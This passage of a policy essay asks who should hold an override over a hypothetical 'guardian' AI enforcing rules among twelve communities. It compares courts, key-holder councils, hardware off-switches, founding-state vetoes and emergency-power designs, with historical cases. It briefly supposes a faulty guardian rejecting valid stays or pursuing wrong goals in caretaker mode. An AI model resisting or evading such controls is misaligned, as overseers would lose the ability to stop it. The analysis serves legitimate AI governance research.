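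This kept the internet running, but it would be a poor way to control a guardian. Volunteers who mail their keys to the organization they are supposed to check can no longer act as a check on it. And if a guardian needed signed approval to keep working, a council that signed nine months of approvals in advance could not stop it during those months by refusing to sign.

### Nine signatures out of twelve

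Blockchain security councils come closest to holding an override, because their members decide whether to intervene. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. The Arbitrum network processes transactions cheaply and records them on a larger blockchain, Ethereum. People who own Arbitrum's tokens vote on changes to its software, but voting is slow, so they also elect a twelve-member Security Council. In an emergency, any nine members can change the software immediately.

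*Security Council Elections 101*, a guide for voters, counted only two emergency actions up to late 2025. At least three more followed in 2026.

| Date | What the council did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Fixed two flaws that could have halted the network | 7 days from the alert |
| October 2025 | Changed a setting to prevent a software fault | 2 hours 7 minutes from the alert |
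| April 2026 | Froze about $71 million stolen from Kelp DAO, a digital finance project | Acted on the Monday night after a weekend theft |
| May 2026 | Blocked a message that could have stopped voters from changing the software | 2 days 18 hours from the alert |
| October 2026 | Froze assets stolen from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange | 4 hours from the start of the theft |

Collecting nine signatures rarely caused the delay. Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* (2024) explains that members had enough signatures after about four days but waited three more so that the people running the network's computers could update them. In the two-hour case, eleven of the twelve members were available, according to Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025). In May 2026, reviewing the problem and preparing a fix took almost three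 days, while signing the fix and carrying it out took 40 minutes, according to Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026).

Four hours was still too slow to stop the theft from Binance. Live Trading News' *Binance* (2026) cites the analysis firm TRM Labs, which found that most of the roughly $6.3 billion left the exchange in about 20 minutes. Tether and Circle, two companies that issue digital dollars, froze some of it within about 40 minutes of the largest transfer. Each could act without anyone else's signature.

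The Kelp DAO freeze drew the most objections. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council temporarily replaced part of Arbitrum's software, used the new version to move the money out of the thief's reach with a transaction sent in the thief's name, and then restored the original. In a reply to that notice, Robby Greenfield of the website Tokedex approved of the result but pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address for any purpose. Others asked who could request such an action and complained that there were no published rules on when the council could take one. In *Arbitrum Freezes $71M in ETH Linked to Kelp DAO Exploit*, Frances (2026) quotes council member Griff Green as saying that the decision followed "countless hours of debates".

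Greenfield's objection matters for a guardian because a council that can rewrite software to stop a theft can also rewrite it to commit one. To limit key holders to overrides, the federation would have to build locks that accept a stay from them but never new software.

The council could freeze the money, but only the token owners could release it, as The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reported. The lawyer Charlie Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, then served a restraining notice on behalf of other claimants, who had court judgments against North Korea. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports that almost 91% of votes favoured releasing the money to help repair the damage from the theft, but a court order blocked the release.

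After the October freeze, Binance asked for its assets back and offered to cover council members' legal costs without limit, according to Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets*. The vote on returning the assets had reached quorum by December, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Such protection makes holders less afraid to act. But if a laboratory could make the same offer before a vote on its request for a stay, holders would have a reason to favour applicants with money.

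### Stopping the chips

Several proposals would build control into the hardware that runs AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) called for an international off-switch shared by countries including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use "Off Switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt AI development. They treat the features it would need as an open research question.

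One detailed hardware design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control some logic that the chip cannot work without. Permission to run would work like this:

1. A block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorizes the chip's use.
2. The authorizer signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
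3. The block checks the signature and adds to its stored allowance.
4. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. At zero, the block shuts off the logic it controls.

The chip therefore stops unless somebody keeps approving it. Petrie chose this default because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that someone has hidden and disconnected from the internet. To use a chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of its blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Ten thousand blocks would take up only about 0.5% of a large AI chip.

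Anyone who stole the signing key could approve unlimited use, so Petrie suggests that several independent parties should have to cooperate to use the key. He does not specify who they would be. He also suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not halt every chip, but this would also delay a deliberate stop. If licences last three days, a refusal to renew takes effect a day and a half later on average.

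A related proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would put a separate processor beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. The processor would check that the chip's work followed agreed rules, and several parties would have to approve any change to those rules. This is far more useful than a plain off-switch, but it gives the key holders a share in both making the rules and stopping the machine.

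Cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account, but controls built into the chip itself remain "largely theoretical", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). New chips take years to design, and replacing the old ones takes longer. Even if such controls existed, switching off the guardian's chips would be a general pause, not a stay.

### Who checks the command?

If anyone could stop the guardian, the way anyone can stop an escalator, the eight communities would stop it at the river, and a thief might stop it before a robbery. Perez's example of an AI agent that shut down for a stranger using its owner's name shows that a claimed identity is poor evidence of who someone is.

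A stop command therefore needs a digital signature. The holder uses a private key to sign one exact message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If somebody changes a single digit of the message, the check fails. The message should state which order it suspends, on what terms and until when, and include a number that the lock will accept only once. Otherwise, someone could record a genuine command for a general pause in January and send it again in June. The random numbers in Petrie's design likewise prevent old licences from working twice.

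Something other than the guardian must check the signatures, because a faulty guardian could reject a valid stay or claim that the holders had signed under threat. The claim might be true, and somebody should investigate it, but the guardian should obey the stay in the meantime. In Petrie's design, each block trusts nothing outside itself, so a guardian could carry a licence to its own chips but could not forge one. The federation's locks could work similarly, but stay orders would have to reach them over a communication line that the guardian doesn't control.

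Even if signatures are checked perfectly, a valid one doesn't prove that the key holder meant to approve the action. Binance said it had found no evidence that its keys were stolen, yet its wallets produced valid signatures for the thief. TRM Labs thinks the attacker probably made the exchange's own signing system approve the transfers. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, after tampering with the web page its key holders used, so that several of them approved what looked like a routine transfer. More signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same page.

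A signature shows that somebody used a key. With careful procedures, it can also show that the holder understood the message and agreed to it, but not that the holder was right about the laboratory.

### How a council can fail

In March 2022, thieves stole about $600 million from Ronin, a network built for a video game. Transfers needed five of nine keys, the same threshold that this federation might choose. But the company behind the game controlled four of the nine. An outside group held another and had let the company sign on its behalf during a busy period. Nobody had withdrawn that permission, so a single break-in at the company gave the thieves all five keys. Nobody noticed the theft for six days.

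Ronin had nine keys but far fewer than nine independent holders, so one break-in compromised several keys at once. Holders with different employers can still be too similar. At least five of the twelve members on the Arbitrum Foundation's October 2025 list came from firms or groups that audit or analyse blockchain software. They can read a proposed fix quickly, but they may trust the same tools and overlook the same kinds of flaw.

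If council members' names are public, the communities can hold them responsible, but criminals also learn whose families to threaten. Keeping the names secret would reduce that danger but make it almost impossible to dismiss a corrupt holder. Having the holders live in different countries would also help protect against threats, as would an alarm key, which appears to work normally but warns the others that its owner is acting under threat. With multi-signature approval, the signatures would at least identify any holders who colluded. If they held shares of a secret instead, any five could rebuild the key privately and use it later without revealing who they were.

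Keys also get lost. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to discard an election because one of three trustees had lost a key and counting the votes required all three. It then changed the rule to require only two. A five-of-nine council can lose four keys and still act. Losing a fifth would stop a guardian that needs the council's licences to keep running, but nobody could stop a guardian that runs by default until five holders stop it. Backups prevent this, but they also create more copies for thieves to steal.

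Replacing a holder is easy under multi-signature approval, because the locks can delete the old key from their list and add a new one. Replacement is harder with chips like Petrie's, where manufacturers would build the public key into the circuit. If a council had split the matching private key into shares, former holders could keep theirs, and any five who had served together could still rebuild the key. Holders can exchange their shares for new ones without changing the key, but nobody can prove that the old shares have been destroyed.

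The power to choose replacements can matter more than any single key. Six of Arbitrum's twelve seats come up for election every six months, according to BeInCrypto's *ArbitrumDAO Sends ARB Price Soaring With New Security Council Election* (2026), and people with more tokens have more votes. Someone who bought enough tokens to win every seat could fill six at one election and control the whole council six months later. Six seats are too few to take emergency action but more than the four needed to block it. Regular elections also do not guarantee new people. At least three of the six winners named in DEXTools' *Arbitrum DAO Elects New Security Council May 21, 2026* (2026) appear to have been on the October 2025 list too.

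Dismissal can also fail. In a security review, *Offchain Security Council Rotation Update*, Grieco and Bansal (2025) found that removing a member offers no protection when voters have already elected the cohort. A federation would need to ensure that a holder dismissed for corruption could not return a month later through an election already held.

Even if the council is elected, whoever can edit the locks' list of valid keys can replace all its members in a few seconds. Requiring only the council's approval for changes to the list would stop engineers and founders from doing this, but the members could then choose their own successors. The communities would need to appoint the key holders and have a separate group confirm that the list matched those appointments.

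### Five signatures at the laboratory and the river

Suppose the federation has nine holders and any five can issue a stay. In case A, they have 24 hours. Judging by Arbitrum's record, that is enough time to sign but perhaps not to understand a difficult problem, and these holders would have to understand virology.

They would still do better than twelve governments if they acted as individuals. Suppose the vaccine is genuine, and each holder independently has an 80% chance of answering in time and supporting the stay. The laboratory then has a 98% chance of getting five signatures. But if three holders come from the communities bordering the laboratory and refuse out of fear, it needs five of the other six, and its chance falls to 66%. A dangerous laboratory with a persuasive director might be just as likely to get the signatures, so the holders would need the same independent virologists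 as a court.

In case B, the council's protection depends on who its members are. A judge would need a legal reason to lift the river order, but any five key holders could lift it without one. If two-thirds of the communities can choose the holders, the eight allies can fill all nine seats and then take the water.

Drawing the holders by lot from all residents would weaken the allies' control. In the version of the federation where the allies have 60% of the people, there is a 73% chance that at least five of the nine holders come from the alliance. The seizure would therefore have a 73% chance of success if every holder from the alliance voted for it and nobody else did. If each holder from the alliance had only a 50% chance of supporting it, and still nobody else did, the chance of success would fall to 10%.

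Bribery is a greater danger with a council than under a supermajority vote. The river was worth 80 to the alliance, so an equal share for a ninth community was 8.9, which would have to satisfy a whole population. The alliance could offer five council members 16 each and break even, and most people would probably accept far less than a community's share of a river. The signatures would show which members had sold the neighbour's protection, but perhaps not until the eight communities had the water.

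The locks could require one of the five signatures to come from a holder chosen by the community the order protects. The neighbour's holder would refuse to give up the river. At the laboratory, though, the order protects the communities next door, and their holder could keep refusing to sign until the cultures died.

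## Should the founding states hold it?

The three founders built the guardian and house its computers, so they could probably stop it even if the framework didn't allow it. Giving them the override would legalize a power they already have. States are also more willing to build a guardian if they know they can stop it. But a founder might use the override to exempt itself and its allies from the rules.

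### Why founders want a way out

Suppose a state expects to gain 20 from a guardian that works, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it will go badly wrong and the state will lose 300. If nobody can stop the guardian, building it is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 300 = −12, so a cautious state won't build it. If an override would prevent nine out of ten such disasters, building the guardian is worth 18 − 3 = 15.

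The founder doesn't have to hold that override itself. If an override prevents a share *c* of the disasters, building the guardian is worth 18 − 30(1 − *c*), which is positive when *c* is above 0.4, so a court that prevented half of them would be good enough. But founders can still insist on more, because the other communities cannot have a guardian without them.

Great powers have made this kind of demand before. At the San Francisco conference that founded the UN in 1945, Australia led smaller states in a failed attempt to narrow the veto of the five permanent members of the Security Council. The American senator Tom Connally told them they could defeat the veto, but they would be tearing up the UN Charter, and he ripped up a copy in front of them.

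A better argument for the founders than their bargaining power is that their engineers know the guardian's software and may recognize a fault that a judge would miss. A founder that controls the building can also cut the electricity, which works even if the guardian has stopped obeying orders.

### Pulling the plug

This physical power differs from a legal right to override. A host can switch off the machines, arrest the operators or invoke its own laws, as the US government did with export controls in June 2026. Such actions usually cause a general pause that exposes the host along with everyone else. A legal right to suspend a single order would suit a founder with bad intentions far better, because using it would harm the founder much less.

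A legal right also brings cooperation, because locks in all twelve communities would accept a lawful stay and officials would respect it. A founder that cut the power without that right would be openly breaking the framework, and the other communities could treat that as an attack. Founders left off the framework's list of override holders could therefore still act against the guardian, but by cruder and more damaging means.

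The federation could limit even that power by spreading out the computers. Suppose each founder hosts one site, and the locks act on an order only if two sites approve it. A single founder could then neither halt enforcement by unplugging its site nor send false orders from it. Two founders acting together could still halt enforcement or send false orders, so it would be safer to put some sites in communities that are not founders.

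### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over whether the most powerful states should be able to block enforcement against themselves. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and license and inspect the rest. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for immediate and certain punishment of violators and said no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment.

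Baruch's main reason was speed. He wanted the authority's plants distributed throughout the world so that no one country would host them all, but this meant each host could seize a plant. He estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, while one that seized a plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he said. He also argued that no country would give up a winning weapon without a guarantee of safety, and that a promise was no guarantee if violators could veto it. He did not propose changing the veto on any other subject.

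The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, refused. He held that sovereignty was a cornerstone of the UN and that weakening the veto could be fatal to it, as the Otago Daily Times (1946) reported. He set out his case more fully in February 1947, in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). He agreed that violators should be punished and that inspectors could decide some matters by majority vote. But the Charter required the five permanent members to agree on sanctions, and he argued that dropping that rule would mean assuming from the start that the great powers were the likely violators.

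Gromyko also accused the United States of trying to keep a monopoly, and of using its continued production of bombs to put pressure on other countries. The order of steps the United States proposed gave him grounds for suspicion. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the United States offered to reduce its arsenal in stages, each only after the matching stage of international control was in place, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban first. Both countries would have lost their veto over punishments for atomic violations, but for some time only the United States would have had atomic bombs.

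The Soviet Union could also expect to lose most votes. When the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American proposals in December 1946, ten of its twelve members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. A rule that let the majority punish violators would have seemed much more threatening to the Soviet Union than to the United States.

The American delegate Warren Austin replied to Gromyko that the two sides seemed to agree on enforcement and differed on a point of law. He thought safeguards could fit within the Charter without relying solely on the Security Council to enforce them. Neither side changed its position, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

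It is hard to say how much the veto mattered to this failure. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. But delegates who applauded Baruch's speech privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*. A veto also would not have fully protected a violator. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* lists proposed treaty terms under which a grave violation might give other states a right to defend themselves without the Council's permission.

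The founders of a guardian AI could make an offer like Baruch's, in which every community gives up its legal override on equal terms. Communities that host none of the guardian's computers should notice that the hosts would still have a physical override.

### What the permanent members did with their veto

The Soviet Union and its successor Russia have cast more than 120 vetoes since 1946, and the United States more than 80. China, Britain and France have cast far fewer. Many early Soviet vetoes kept new countries out of the UN, so the totals don't measure how often a state blocked enforcement. But permanent members have repeatedly used the veto to protect themselves or an ally:

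| Year | Who cast the veto | What the resolution would have done |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Britain and France | Called on states not to use force in Egypt, which the two were about to attack |
| 1986 | United States | Called on the United States to comply with a World Court judgment won by Nicaragua |
| 2014 | Russia and China | Referred the war in Syria, Russia's ally, to the International Criminal Court |
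| 2022 | Russia | Condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and demanded its withdrawal |
| 2025 | United States | Demanded a ceasefire in Gaza, where Israel, an American ally, was fighting |

Eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for the Ukraine resolution. Fourteen voted for the Gaza one in September 2025, when the United States vetoed a ceasefire resolution in that war for the sixth time. The Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member. The veto probably blocks more than the record shows, because diplomats often drop a proposal when they know it will fail.

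The Charter does require a country involved in a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on enforcement, and members have mostly ignored the rule. Since 2022, the General Assembly has met to debate each veto within ten working days. The country that cast the veto can explain its decision there, but the debate doesn't overturn it.

Defenders of the veto argue that the great powers would otherwise have stayed out of the UN or left it, as Japan and Germany left the League of Nations in the 1930s. They also argue that a Council that could order war against a nuclear power would be more dangerous than one that could not. The second argument is strong for the UN, whose members would have to fight that war themselves, but weaker for a guardian that can stop an attack by locking depots and disabling vehicles. Still, if the guardian tried to restrain a founding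 state and was too weak to succeed, it might start the war it was meant to prevent.

### Making the powerful ask for a stop

The Security Council's power to halt cases at the International Criminal Court works the opposite way. Under Article 16 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, the Council can halt an investigation or prosecution for twelve months, and can renew the halt. This requires a resolution with nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto. If the Council does nothing, the case continues. One permanent member can therefore block a halt but cannot impose one alone.

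A 1994 draft of the statute had the reverse default. It would have barred prosecutions arising from a situation the Council was treating as a threat to peace, unless the Council agreed. Any permanent member could have blocked such a case by vetoing permission. Singapore proposed the change that led to Article 16.

Kenya tried to use the article in 2013, when its president and deputy president faced charges. Seven members voted for a deferral and eight abstained, so the proposal failed although no one voted against it.

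The United States had more success in 2002 because it could threaten peacekeeping missions. It vetoed the renewal of one in Bosnia, and the Council then granted a twelve-month deferral covering peacekeepers from countries outside the court, which it renewed once. In 2004, after photographs emerged of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, the United States could not find enough votes for another renewal and gave up. Because the deferral had a time limit, critics could end it by withholding their support, without needing a repeal that the United States could veto.

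A similar rule for the federation might require eight of the twelve communities to vote for a stay and no founder to vote against it. In the river case, the eight allies have enough votes, but either of the two founders outside the alliance could block them. If all three founders joined the alliance, the rule would not protect the neighbour.

### Who would hold an international off switch?

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, face a similar choice. Their off switch would work worldwide, so it is closer to a general pause than to a stay. They say the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states might legitimately use it, but they leave open which would be best. Their research questions include how to balance false alarms against missed dangers, who would be in the chain of command, and how to prevent anyone from seizing the switch illegitimately.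 They also ask how to keep hackers, or an AI system with bad goals, from using it to shut down other systems.

They favour a treaty with the same obligations for every member, and argue that this carries less risk of authoritarian control than letting the United States build a decisive lead and impose a halt on everyone else. They still rate the risk of harmful political lock-in under their own plan as medium. They also suggest that a first version might operate only within the United States, which would give the switch first to the country with the most advanced AI companies. Anyone seeking a treaty would then have to persuade that country to share it.

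A treaty might also be unable to choose its own veto holders. Every nuclear-armed state could have a veto in practice, since other states would hesitate to enforce a halt on a country that might answer with nuclear weapons. Nine countries have them, and only five of those are permanent members of the Security Council. But a threat of nuclear war over a minor restriction would be hard to believe, whereas a legal veto is very easy to use. Writing these practical vetoes into law would let states use them in small disputes as well as desperate ones.

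### Can founders promise to behave?

The other communities might accept founders with special powers if they could trust them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is the most detailed work on how to earn such trust. It examines how the United States could reassure its rivals if it alone acquired AI powerful enough to threaten their survival. A rival that feared for its survival might attack before the AI was ready.

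A founding state's promise not to misuse the guardian is weak evidence, because an aggressive state would make the same promise. Spending money to show goodwill is weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose misusing the guardian would be worth 50 to an aggressive founder. It could spend 30 on gifts to its neighbours first and still come out 20 ahead. A deposit that the founder forfeits if it misuses the guardian works better. With a deposit of 60, misuse would leave the aggressive founder 10 worse off, while an honest founder would lose nothing.

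Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could be computer chips. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country where it had little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The founders could do something similar by placing much of the guardian's hardware in other communities, which would also reduce their power to shut it down.

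This has several problems. A deposit that looks huge today may look trivial to a state that powerful AI has made far richer. An aggressive state might take the deposit back by force, although it would have to attack the host at the same time as its intended victim. And a state that sincerely means to behave may change its mind once it has overwhelming power or new leaders.

Another option is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model specification, the document that describes how a developer wants its AI to behave. Patell and Guest think this would send a useful signal even if officials could get around it. It would be much less reliable as a guarantee, because developers cannot yet make AI systems follow such documents reliably, and outsiders would have to check that there was no secret system without the rule. Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are unsure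 whether the leading state will gain such an advantage or would want to abuse it, because modest reassurance may then be enough to prevent an attack.

### Privileges that outlast their reasons

Even founders who behave well may keep their powers for too long. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council were the main victors of the Second World War. The UN has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193, but India, Brazil, Japan, Germany and every African country still lack a permanent seat. Amending the Charter requires ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent ones, so each of the five can block an amendment that would remove its veto. In 1945, smaller states won a clause that put a proposal for a conference to review the Charter on the General Assembly's agenda within ten years. The Assembly agreed in 1955 to hold the conference at an appropriate time, but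 it has never taken place.

An expiry date avoids the need for an amendment, but it works only if the other members are willing to let the privilege lapse. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five states as nuclear powers and forbids the rest to acquire nuclear weapons. It took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years. In 1995, its members extended it indefinitely in return for promises that included further work on disarmament. Most of them valued the treaty too much to risk losing it, and they gave up the leverage of a future renewal vote when they extended it. The federation could avoid that choice by having the founders' override expire after ten years while the guardian continued. The founders should have no vote on extending the override, and the computers should move by the same date so that the founders don't keep physical power over the guardian.

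Rotating the privilege shares it but doesn't make it safe. Suppose the federation drew three communities at random each year and let any one of them suspend an order. The draw would include at least one of the eight river allies 98% of the time. If all three had to agree, the allies would fill all three places about a quarter of the time, so they could wait for a year when they did.

Admitting new holders can increase the risk of abuse. If each holder has a 5% chance of abusing its power in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will is 14% with three holders, 26% with six and 46% with all twelve. The newcomers would gain equal status with the founders, but everyone would face this higher risk. Admitting them reduces the risk only if the number of holders who must agree also rises.

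### One founder's signature

If any one founder may suspend any of the guardian's orders, the laboratory in case A can ask three governments and needs only one to agree. If its work is sound and each founder independently has a 70% chance of reading the evidence in time and agreeing, the laboratory has a 97% chance of a stay. Competition between founders also helps the laboratory, because one that demanded half the vaccine in return for a stay might lose the deal to one that asked for less.

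A dangerous laboratory has three chances as well. If each founder would mistakenly support it 20% of the time, it gets a stay 49% of the time. A laboratory inside a founder's own borders hardly needs to ask anyone else, because its government could suspend every order against it. Requiring more founders to agree changes the results:

| Founders who must agree | Chance that a sound laboratory gets a stay | Chance that a dangerous one does | Can the allies lift the river order? |
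|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 97% | 49% | Yes |
| Two of three | 78% | 10% | Only if they win over another founder |
| All three | 34% | 1% | Only if they win over both |

In case B, the founder in the alliance suspends the river order and the eight take the water. The founder doesn't need evidence that the guardian made a mistake, and it doesn't have to persuade the other two founders. They can also suspend orders, but that power doesn't let them cancel the first founder's suspension.

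Limiting founders to general pauses would help the neighbour. With the figures from the extortion example, each of the eight allies would lose 20 from a pause and gain a share of the river worth 10. They would go ahead only if they trusted each other enough to bring that loss below 10 each. But the laboratory would again have no stay of its own.

The other two founders might not accept the suspension. They host two of the three sites, and if two sites are enough to command the locks and the locks do not check for the suspension themselves, they could keep the river order in force. The neighbour would keep its water, but only because two founders had ignored a lawful override. They could do the same the next time a founder suspended an order they liked.

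## Can the power be divided so that no holder rules?

When a court, a supermajority of communities, a council of key holders or the founding states held the override alone, each had trouble with the laboratory, the river or both. The federation could instead give each body a different part of the power. States have long faced a similar problem with emergency powers, because someone has to be able to act quickly in a crisis but not stay in charge afterwards.

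### How Rome divided emergency power

The Roman Republic gave its highest office to two consuls, who served for a year and could veto each other. This made it hard for either to become a king, but it could also leave Rome deadlocked during an invasion. In a crisis, the Senate could ask the consuls to appoint a dictator, whom neither could veto. The consul who made the appointment normally chose somebody else, so declaring an emergency meant handing power to another man. By tradition, the dictator resigned when he had finished his task, and after six months at the latest.

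Rome's first recorded dictator took office in 501 BC, and another 87 dictatorships had followed by 202 BC. Van den Berge writes in *Roman Dictatorship* that no abuse of the office is reported before the first century BC. He doubts that strict rules explain this record, citing the legal historian Marc de Wilde's finding that six of the 94 recorded dictators stayed in office well beyond six months, apparently without controversy. In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies*, Nomi Claire Lazar lists seven dictators whose laws significantly changed the structure of government.

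De Wilde thinks informal restraints mattered more, above all *fides publica*, or good faith in public office. Romans treated it as a legal, moral and religious duty. Twelve communities that live by different values might share no such standard, so they would have to rely more on written limits than Rome did.

The dictatorship fell out of use after 202 BC. Sulla revived it in 82 BC, when he had just won a civil war and his army controlled Rome. A special law made him dictator with no time limit, approved his earlier killings of political enemies and let him rewrite the constitution. He eventually resigned, but nobody could have forced him to. Julius Caesar held the office for eleven days in 49 BC, then was appointed for ten years in 46 BC and for life in 44 BC. A group of senators killed him weeks later.

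Rome still had separate bodies to appoint a dictator, but they could not refuse a man with an army. A federation that splits the override among several bodies has the same weakness if one alliance can threaten or staff them all.

### Majorities that have to grow

*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) distinguishes two ways for a democracy to provide emergency powers. In the constitutional model, the constitution sets out who can declare an emergency and what powers follow. In the original Roman version, one body declares the emergency and someone else uses the powers, which exist to restore the old order. In the legislative model, parliament lends the executive special powers through an ordinary statute. Parliament can supervise their use, but the statute may stay in force long after the danger has passed.

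Unions of states also face this choice. Arribas (2024), in *Regulating European emergency powers*, prefers the constitutional model for the EU and argues that the lack of a comprehensive framework has encouraged "creative institutional practices". A federation without rules for stopping its guardian would probably improvise too, as the US government did with export law in June 2026.

Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional scholar, proposed in 2004 that an emergency should become harder to extend the longer it lasts. He was thinking of terrorist attacks, after which a frightened public might accept detention without the usual evidence. The table shows his figures and what they would mean in a federation of twelve.

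| Period | Support Ackerman would require | Communities, out of twelve |
|---|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature is not in session | The executive alone | None |
| Next two or three months | A majority | 7 |
| Next two months | 60% | 8 |
| Next two months | 70% | 9 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 10 |

Each vote makes legislators reconsider whether the emergency is still necessary. Because the government knows it will soon need its opponents' votes, it also has a reason to use its powers mildly. France had no such rising threshold when it declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. The declaration was for twelve days, but parliament kept extending it for almost two years.

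Ackerman expected governments to hide their abuses to keep winning these votes, so he would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents. In the federation, the communities that voted against a pause could hold most of the seats on the committee that investigates it.

Ackerman's critics worried about having an emergency procedure at all. The constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, in *The anti-emergency Constitution*, objected to the idea that a constitution should contain gaps during which those in power take steps to save the nation. Katz and McCubbins (2018), in *Constitutions of Exception*, argue that clauses allowing the constitution to be lawfully suspended threaten democratic stability. Governments do use such clauses, and *The architecture of emergency constitutions* counts at least 137 countries that declared a state of emergency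 between 1985 and 2014. Ackerman accepted that a new procedure might tempt officials to use it in moderate crises, but he thought judges alone could not hold back a panic.

Rising majorities have a different effect on a guardian, because the emergency measure here is to *stop* enforcement. If a vote to extend the pause fails, enforcement resumes. Once an extension needs ten votes, any three communities can block it, so a faulty guardian would need the support of only three to resume. But ten communities could keep extending the pause indefinitely, which would amount to a permanent shutdown.

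### One possible division

The arrangement below uses invented numbers to illustrate how these ideas could be combined. It is not a recommendation. The twelve communities elect the nine-member council, with seats allotted in proportion to votes, so the eight river allies can choose six members.

| Power | Who holds it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Order a general pause | Any five of nine council members | Three days |
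| Extend a pause | 7 communities, then 8, 9 and 10 | Two weeks for each vote |
| End a pause early | The court | It cannot prolong a pause, or end one that ten communities support |
| Stay one order | The court | Thirty days, once per order |
| Remove a protection | Nine communities, plus every community that would lose it | None |

The council has the power to order a general pause because a small group can act overnight. *The political constitution of emergency powers* (2008) finds that political controls on emergency powers can sometimes take effect faster than legal ones. A general pause is also a poor tool for extortion because it exposes council members' own communities.

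A stay can expose just one community, so the power to grant it belongs to a body that must give legal reasons and hear both sides. Removing a protection is the most dangerous power because the change is selective and permanent. Requiring nine votes forces the eight to find outside support, and the consent rule prevents the outsiders from trading away protection of the neighbour's river. The same rule must cover changes to the framework, since those could also remove a protection.

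Pauses expire after three days so that the council cannot turn one into a shutdown. The court decides whether to restart the AI early, because the council might be slow to admit a mistake and communities that profit from the pause might vote to extend it.

The federation could also forbid changes to the framework during a pause. Albert and Roznai point out in *Emergency Unamendability* that similar bans in national constitutions can stop politicians from exploiting a crisis but can also stop them from adapting the constitution to deal with it. If the guardian's fault lay in one of its rules, the communities could not change that rule until the guardian was running again.

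### What the division costs

Some faults are beyond the power of every holder, because an override can stop the guardian from acting but cannot make it do its job. If the guardian quietly neglects some communities, there is no order for the court to stay, and a pause would leave those communities even less protected.

The outdated drone rule is also harder to fix. It protects all twelve communities from drone attacks, so any one of them can refuse to change it or demand payment for agreeing.

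Several holders may also each wait for another to act. Perez notes that at the escalator near Boston, two riders pulled briefly at the trapped man and then moved on. If three holders would each respond to a fault 60% of the time because they expect the others to respond, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%. A single body that would respond 95% of the time would be more reliable.

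Holders can also issue conflicting orders. If a judge refuses to stay the seal on a laboratory, the laboratory's director could ask the council for a general pause, which would leave the building open and unguarded. The rules would have to keep an order in force during a pause if the court has refused to stay it. None of the forty instruments in Perez's survey fully explains how to coordinate stops or what to preserve during one, so the federation would have little to copy.

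Short pauses can add up to a long one, because five council members could let a pause lapse and order another an hour later. Banning a second pause on the same grounds would only encourage them to invent new grounds. Ackerman's better answer is to lower the majority required for a new emergency only gradually after one ends, over the same periods in which it rose. The federation could similarly require six signatures for a second pause within two months and seven for a third. With seven required, the chance of missing a real fault would be 5.3%, as in the earlier example of nine holders.

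An alliance can also take advantage of a pause it didn't cause. If there is a 20% chance each year that the council has a good reason to pause the guardian, there is an 89% chance of at least one pause within ten years, and the eight would only have to keep their convoys ready until then.

### Who protects the communities during a pause?

The guardian could switch to a caretaker mode instead of stopping completely. It would issue no new orders, but military depots would stay locked and existing barriers closed. If this prevented four-fifths of the harm from a general pause in the extortion example, the holder would lose 4 instead of 20 and the victim 10 instead of 50. The holder could then demand only a fifth as much.

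A caretaker that shares the guardian's software may share its faults, and a guardian with the wrong goals could keep pursuing them in caretaker mode. The caretaker should therefore be a separate, much simpler device, such as locks that stay shut unless they receive a valid signature to open. Perez also recommends fallbacks that do not rely on AI. But simple locks cannot recognize an unfamiliar kind of attack, and they might trap people inside a depot during a fire.

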